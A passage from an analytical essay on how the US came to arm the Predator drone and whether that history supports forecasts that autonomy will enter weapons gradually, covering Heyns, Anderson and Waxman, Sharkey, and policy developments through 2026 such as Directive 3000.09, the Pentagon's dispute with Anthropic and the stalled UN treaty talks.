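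Fuller is wrong about a decision to deploy. Whittle is right about the outcome, but he probably overstates the legal disagreement, since the deputies had dealt with that question five weeks earlier. The advisers instead discussed whether the CIA or the Pentagon should have the authority to fire. They also disagreed about the plan itself. Paul O'Neill, the treasury secretary, was uneasy about trying to kill an individual. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, preferred to go after bin Laden in a larger air strike.

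Rice's staff had told her that the Predator was not ready to deploy, and she talked of using it in the spring of 2002. The staff's assessment was fair, because the Hellfire's warhead still needed work and the missile, in the configuration that the Air Force planned through mid-2001, could not hit a moving vehicle. The arguments in Washington could have kept the weapon from being used, but the Commission found that they had little effect on the pace of the work, which depended on officers and engineers.

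### The first strikes

Unlike the treaty obstacle, the argument over authority ended because of the attacks of 11 September, and it ended within a week. On 17 September, Fuller reports, Bush signed a document creating a secret list of people the Counterterrorist Center was authorized to kill. Nobody had persuaded Tenet that his questions were mistaken, but resistance like his could not withstand the pressure for retribution after the attacks.

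The Air Force sent three armed Predators to Uzbekistan, and one crashed before the war started. The order that formally created the unit flying them, dated 18 September, did not explain its mission. The first strike, on 7 October, was part of a CIA mission flown by an Air Force crew, but General Franks gave the order to fire. Mullah Omar, whom the crew had been following, escaped. In a 2014 article on his research, Whittle attributes the escape to confusion over command and control. Tenet had raised this issue beforehand, when he asked what the chain of command would be.

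The Predator soon helped kill Mohammed Atef, bin Laden's military commander. But a strike near Khost, in eastern Afghanistan, on 4 February 2002 showed how little a crew might know about the people on its screen. A Predator killed three men, and some speculated that one of them, who was tall, was bin Laden. Local people told reporters that the dead were villagers collecting scrap metal. Pentagon officials defended the target as appropriate but conceded that they did not know who the men were. Height had also helped draw attention to the figure in white that an unarmed Predator watched in 2000.

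In November 2002 a Predator killed a senior al-Qaeda operative and five companions in Yemen, far from the war in Afghanistan, where the armed Predator had fired its first shot thirteen months earlier. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Controlling Unmanned Air Vehicles New Challenges* calls the strike a "pinpoint attack". The controversy was about its location. The deputies had discussed killing bin Laden and his lieutenants as self-defense, and an argument of that kind has no obvious geographical limit.

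### Gradual change and sudden shock

Fuller argues that lethal drones were not the result of an overly militarized response to the shock of 11 September. He is right about the weapon itself. By that morning the Air Force had fired Hellfires from Predators, the Pentagon had settled the treaty problem, and the deputies had found that a strike on bin Laden would be lawful. Given Rice's remark about the spring, armed Predators might well have reached Afghanistan in 2002 without the attacks. It is much harder to say whether anyone would have let them fire, because Bush's advisers had failed to decide who could give the order before the attacks. Bush authorized the CIA to kill within six days of them.

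The shock also explains most of the increase in Predator purchases. Before the war, the Air Force requested six Predators for 2002, at $19.6 million, to replace aircraft it expected to lose. Congress then funded 16 for that year, and the Air Force asked for 22 more for 2003. In December 2001 Bush told cadets at a military college that the armed forces did not have enough unmanned vehicles. When General Atomics delivered the last Predator in March 2011, the Air Force had lost or retired more than 90.

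The total number of drones, armed and unarmed, grew even faster. In 2001 a Pentagon report predicted that the military might have 290 drones of three types by 2010. It had nearly 8,000 of fourteen types. Whittle credits the armed Predator with changing how people thought about drones. This is plausible, but demand for video in two long wars must also have contributed a great deal.

Even then, the Air Force expanded its fleet partly under outside pressure. In 2005 it announced plans for up to 15 Predator squadrons, but Grant traces a further expansion to 2008, when exasperated civilian officials dismissed the service's leaders. In 2009 the Air Force announced that it would soon train more pilots for remotely flown aircraft than for fighters and bombers.

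## Does the case support the claim that autonomy will enter weapons step by step?

By the time armed drones had become ordinary weapons, critics of autonomous ones were citing their history as a warning. Christof Heyns, a South African law professor, was then the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, an independent expert who reports to the Human Rights Council. Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, noted that governments able to build autonomous weapons said they did not currently envisage using them. He put little trust in these statements. Spelled out, his argument runs as follows:

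1. Militaries at first used aeroplanes and drones in war only for surveillance, and ruled out attacks because they expected harmful consequences.
2. They abandoned that limit once arming the aircraft offered an advantage.
3. Governments often abandon their first intentions when a technology seems to offer an advantage over an enemy.
4. Autonomous weapons would offer such an advantage.
5. Governments may therefore abandon their assurances about autonomous weapons too, so they should strengthen the law while they still can.

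Heyns drew a modest conclusion, writing only that intentions are "often cast aside". Elsewhere he explained why governments would be tempted. Machines react far faster than people, especially people whose commands have to cross the world, and an autonomous weapon could keep fighting after an enemy cut its communications.

A government can drop an assurance all at once, so this argument alone does not predict small steps. Heyns made that prediction separately. He wrote that developers build robots from parts with many uses, and that the same machine can defuse a bomb or carry a gun, so "bright lines are difficult to find". He warned that "technology creep" might "almost unnoticeably" produce a grave danger. He therefore asked every state to halt at least the testing, production, transfer and use of autonomous weapons until governments had agreed on a framework. He wanted the halt early because,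 although people know little about a technology's risks before it exists, vested interests may block control of it afterwards.

### One forecast, opposite policies

Two American law professors, Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, had already made a similar forecast but drawn the opposite conclusion. They wrote in *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers* (2012) that lethal autonomous machines would inevitably reach the battlefield, but "one small step at a time".

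They used drones to show how autonomy could enter weapons step by step. In 2012 a person still fired every drone's weapons, and they knew of no plan to change that. But software was taking over parts of the flying, such as landing, so that one controller could handle several aircraft. Future aircraft might turn too fast for any human pilot, and their weapons would then have to work at the same speed. Because engineers would be solving a problem of speed or workload at each step, no one would ever have to decide to let a machine kill.

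Their other example is a small armed robot that scouts ahead of peacekeepers. At first the human is "in the loop": the robot alerts a soldier, who decides whether to shoot. In a later model the human is "on the loop", and the robot attacks unless the soldier vetoes it. The designers then realize that an enemy could jam or hack the radio link, so they do without it, which leaves the human "out of the loop".

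Anderson and Waxman thought a treaty banning such weapons would fail. They argued that if the human role shrinks gradually, governments will not agree on where the ban should begin, and that the states whose practice matters most will pay little attention anyway. A ban might also prevent states from developing weapons that spare civilians. They wanted the United States to write its own standards, apply them from the earliest stage of design, explain them in public and persuade its allies to share them. Like Heyns, they wanted to act quickly, because a government's lawyers tend to justify a design once the government has put money and prestige into it.

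The expectation that autonomy will enter weapons step by step does not by itself favor either policy. Heyns added that it may be wrong in principle to let a machine decide to kill, and that some steps may be hard to reverse. Given those premises, an early halt is a sensible precaution. Anderson and Waxman added that other countries will build the weapons anyway, so a halt would mainly restrain the countries that take the law seriously.

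The main question is whether states can draw a line early and hold it, and gradual change is a problem for Heyns here too. He drew his line at machines that select and engage targets by themselves, but he also wrote that a supervisor's power to override may mean little when the machine decides in nanoseconds. Installing a faster processor could therefore move a weapon across his line. Negotiators would have to choose a fairly arbitrary point on a continuum. That doesn't rule out a ban, since laws often do the same, as with speed limits.

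In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Changing Norms in International Relations* (2018), Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argue that states create norms through practice as well as debate. Militaries develop and use weapons in ways that come to seem appropriate, and the resulting standards can contradict principles that the same states profess. If they are right, norms that develop alongside the weapons may simply be those that suit the weapons' owners. The Predator case offers some support for this. The Pentagon itself decided that the INF Treaty allowed the armed version, and armed drones had been in use for more than a decade when the United States and Russia argued over that reading in 2014.

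### Had anyone ruled out armed drones?

Heyns's only source for the claim that militaries had ruled out attacks was a web page about First World War fighter planes. A page like that might support his claim about aeroplanes, but hardly his claim about drones. There is better evidence for the claim about aeroplanes. The 1899 Hague peace conference banned dropping explosives from balloons for five years, and Anderson and Waxman name aeroplanes and submarines as weapons whose legal prohibition eroded.

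The Predator only partly fits the claim about drones. The Pentagon bought it for surveillance and opposed the 1996 proposal to arm it. But the US military had already armed two other drones, the Firebee and DASH. The known reason for Congress's "nonlethal" limit was a missile treaty, whereas Heyns described a fear of what armed drones would do. There is also no sign that anyone had promised to keep the Predator unarmed.

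The best reply is that Heyns's argument does not need the claim that a promise was broken. The governments he was worried about had not promised anything either; they had said that they had no current plans. The Predator case shows that such a statement gives little assurance. The first live shot from the air came less than ten months after General Jumper's announcement, and the State Department's legal objection did not last beyond 2000. This argument is weaker than one based on a broken promise, but the evidence for it is better.

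The case gives less support to the idea that nobody notices the steps, because the Air Force mostly worked in the open. Its July 2001 letters to Congress about a "demonstration" were an exception, and closer to what Heyns feared.

### A person still fired it

A more serious difficulty is that arming the Predator changed what the aircraft carried, but a person still fired its weapons. Heyns described drones as weapons with a human in the loop, and wrote that autonomous weapons would go beyond an upgrade and bring "a change in the identity of those who use them". He was therefore using evidence about an upgrade to predict what he considered a different kind of change.

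In his defense, the comparison is more about how government officials behave when a weapon offers an advantage than about the machines, and officials could behave the same way in both cases. The choice of the Hellfire is slight evidence that they would, since the recorded reasons for passing over an autonomous missile were all practical.

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, avoided the difficulty by reversing the order of events. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), he feared that engineers would perfect an autonomous robot first and arm it afterwards. International law requires states to review new weapons, but an unarmed robot is not a weapon, so the review might come too late. Sharkey called arming such a robot "a relatively simple add-on" and cited the Predator's test shots of February 2001 as proof.

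This analogy is closer than Heyns's because it compares one arming with another. The record supports much of it, since the arming was quick and cheap. But the Predator's legal review came in time and ended in approval. That would probably not reassure Sharkey, who wanted an outright ban.

### The drones that led nowhere

The Predator was a success, and generalizing from it can overlook efforts that stalled or were reversed. The Air Force put no armed Firebee into service, the Navy cancelled DASH, and Air Combat Command removed the lasers from the Predator after Kosovo. The autonomous missile that Jumper's staff considered never entered service either.

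Schneider and Macdonald also cite a much larger failure, the Army's Future Combat Systems, which was meant to link crewed vehicles with robotic ones, drones, sensors and guided munitions. Its requirements were the most complex the Army had ever attempted, and Army leaders cared more about the new crewed vehicles than about the network the robots depended on. Benjamin Jensen, a scholar of military innovation, told them that the Army also struggled to get enough secure bandwidth and that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan used up the money for modernization.

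The Predator may even have delayed autonomy. Schneider and Macdonald describe how Robert Gates, who became defense secretary in 2006, pressed for more Predators and Reapers for the wars under way and had little patience for future weapons such as autonomous long-range munitions. Money and attention went to aircraft that people flew by remote control. For some years, the armed drone's success seems to have hindered its autonomous successors, contrary to what we would expect if each step made the next one easier.

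Some limits have also held. Anderson and Waxman concede that the ban on poison gas remained considerably effective through the twentieth century. Klare (2019) points out in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War* that states banned blinding lasers in 1995. They did so by adding a protocol to the convention under which diplomats now discuss autonomous weapons.

Someone who shares Heyns's fears can answer that an abandoned project can be revived. Most of these programs ended because of cost, procedure or immature technology, all of which can change, and the armed drone did return thirty years after the Firebee fired its missile. It also takes only one successful program to introduce a weapon. I find no good counter to this argument, except that thirty years is a long time. Even if autonomy will eventually arrive, governments could have decades to negotiate first, and Anderson and Waxman's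 word "inevitably" obscures that.

### The record since 2012

Some weapons already had autonomous functions before this debate began. Israel's Harpy, which both Heyns and Sharkey discuss, circles until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it. Sharkey notes that it cannot distinguish a radar at an anti-aircraft station from one on the roof of a school. The Harpy's makers designed it to find its own targets, rather than gradually adding autonomy to a remotely piloted drone.

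The Predator's descendants have changed less than the forecasts might suggest. A crew on the ground still fires the weapons of its larger successor, the MQ-9 Reaper, although *Slippery Slope* (Slijper, 2019), a report for the Dutch peace organization PAX, lists an AI-enhanced version of the Reaper among its examples of growing autonomy. General Atomics' newer YFQ-42A, a jet drone that first flew in August 2025, has an F for "fighter" in its name, and the Air Force openly ordered it as a combat aircraft from the start.

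The best evidence that autonomy will enter weapons step by step comes from Ukraine, where jamming often cuts the radio link between a pilot and an attack drone. Some drones now carry software that tracks the target and steers the last stretch alone. The pilot still chooses the target but cannot call off the attack once the link is gone. Anderson and Waxman had predicted this kind of change and the reason for it. A former Pentagon official argues in War on the Rocks that the war showed the need for AI-enabled weapons, because electronic warfare can disrupt remotely piloted ones.

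The steps toward autonomy need not be hidden. Klare quotes a 2017 US Army strategy that lays out the whole sequence in advance, from tethered machines through remote control and "semi-autonomous functions" to "fully autonomous systems".

US policy has changed mostly through open decisions. In November 2012 the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, which requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. As Lawfare explains, the directive prohibits no type of weapon and only determines which ones need extra review, so Heyns was too generous in praising it as "a form of moratorium". According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), three senior officials must approve a weapon that needs this review before formal development begins. The former official in War on the Rocks recalls that many people in the Pentagon believed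 autonomous weapons were prohibited, and this misreading may have discouraged some projects.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that on 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The decision was made openly, though yearly revisions could make small changes routine. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid update, including any that shortened testing or curtailed human judgment. Five days after the order, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would write the human-judgment requirement into law and forbid using AI to decide on a nuclear launch. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) adds that the bill largely endorses autonomous weapons and that its passage was uncertain.

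Hegseth then announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. Brandi Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it is due to begin operating by October 2027. This too is an open decision, although the command's stated mission is to build and sustain large numbers of cheap uncrewed systems, which may or may not choose their own targets.

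The Pentagon was just as open in its dispute with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. Liang describes the Pentagon's response in February and March as unprecedented coercion of a major American technology firm. The Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld that label in September (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). Trump's June order also bars companies from disabling models the military has deployed (Constantin, *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*, 2026).

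At the UN, governments openly decided to wait. On 21 November 2026, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The convention works by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among those opposed, although campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one. Anderson and Waxman correctly predicted that powerful states would resist. They also expected governments to disagree over how to define an autonomous weapon, but the dispute JURIST describes was over whether the existing laws of war are enough. Government experts will draft a text in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether to make it binding.
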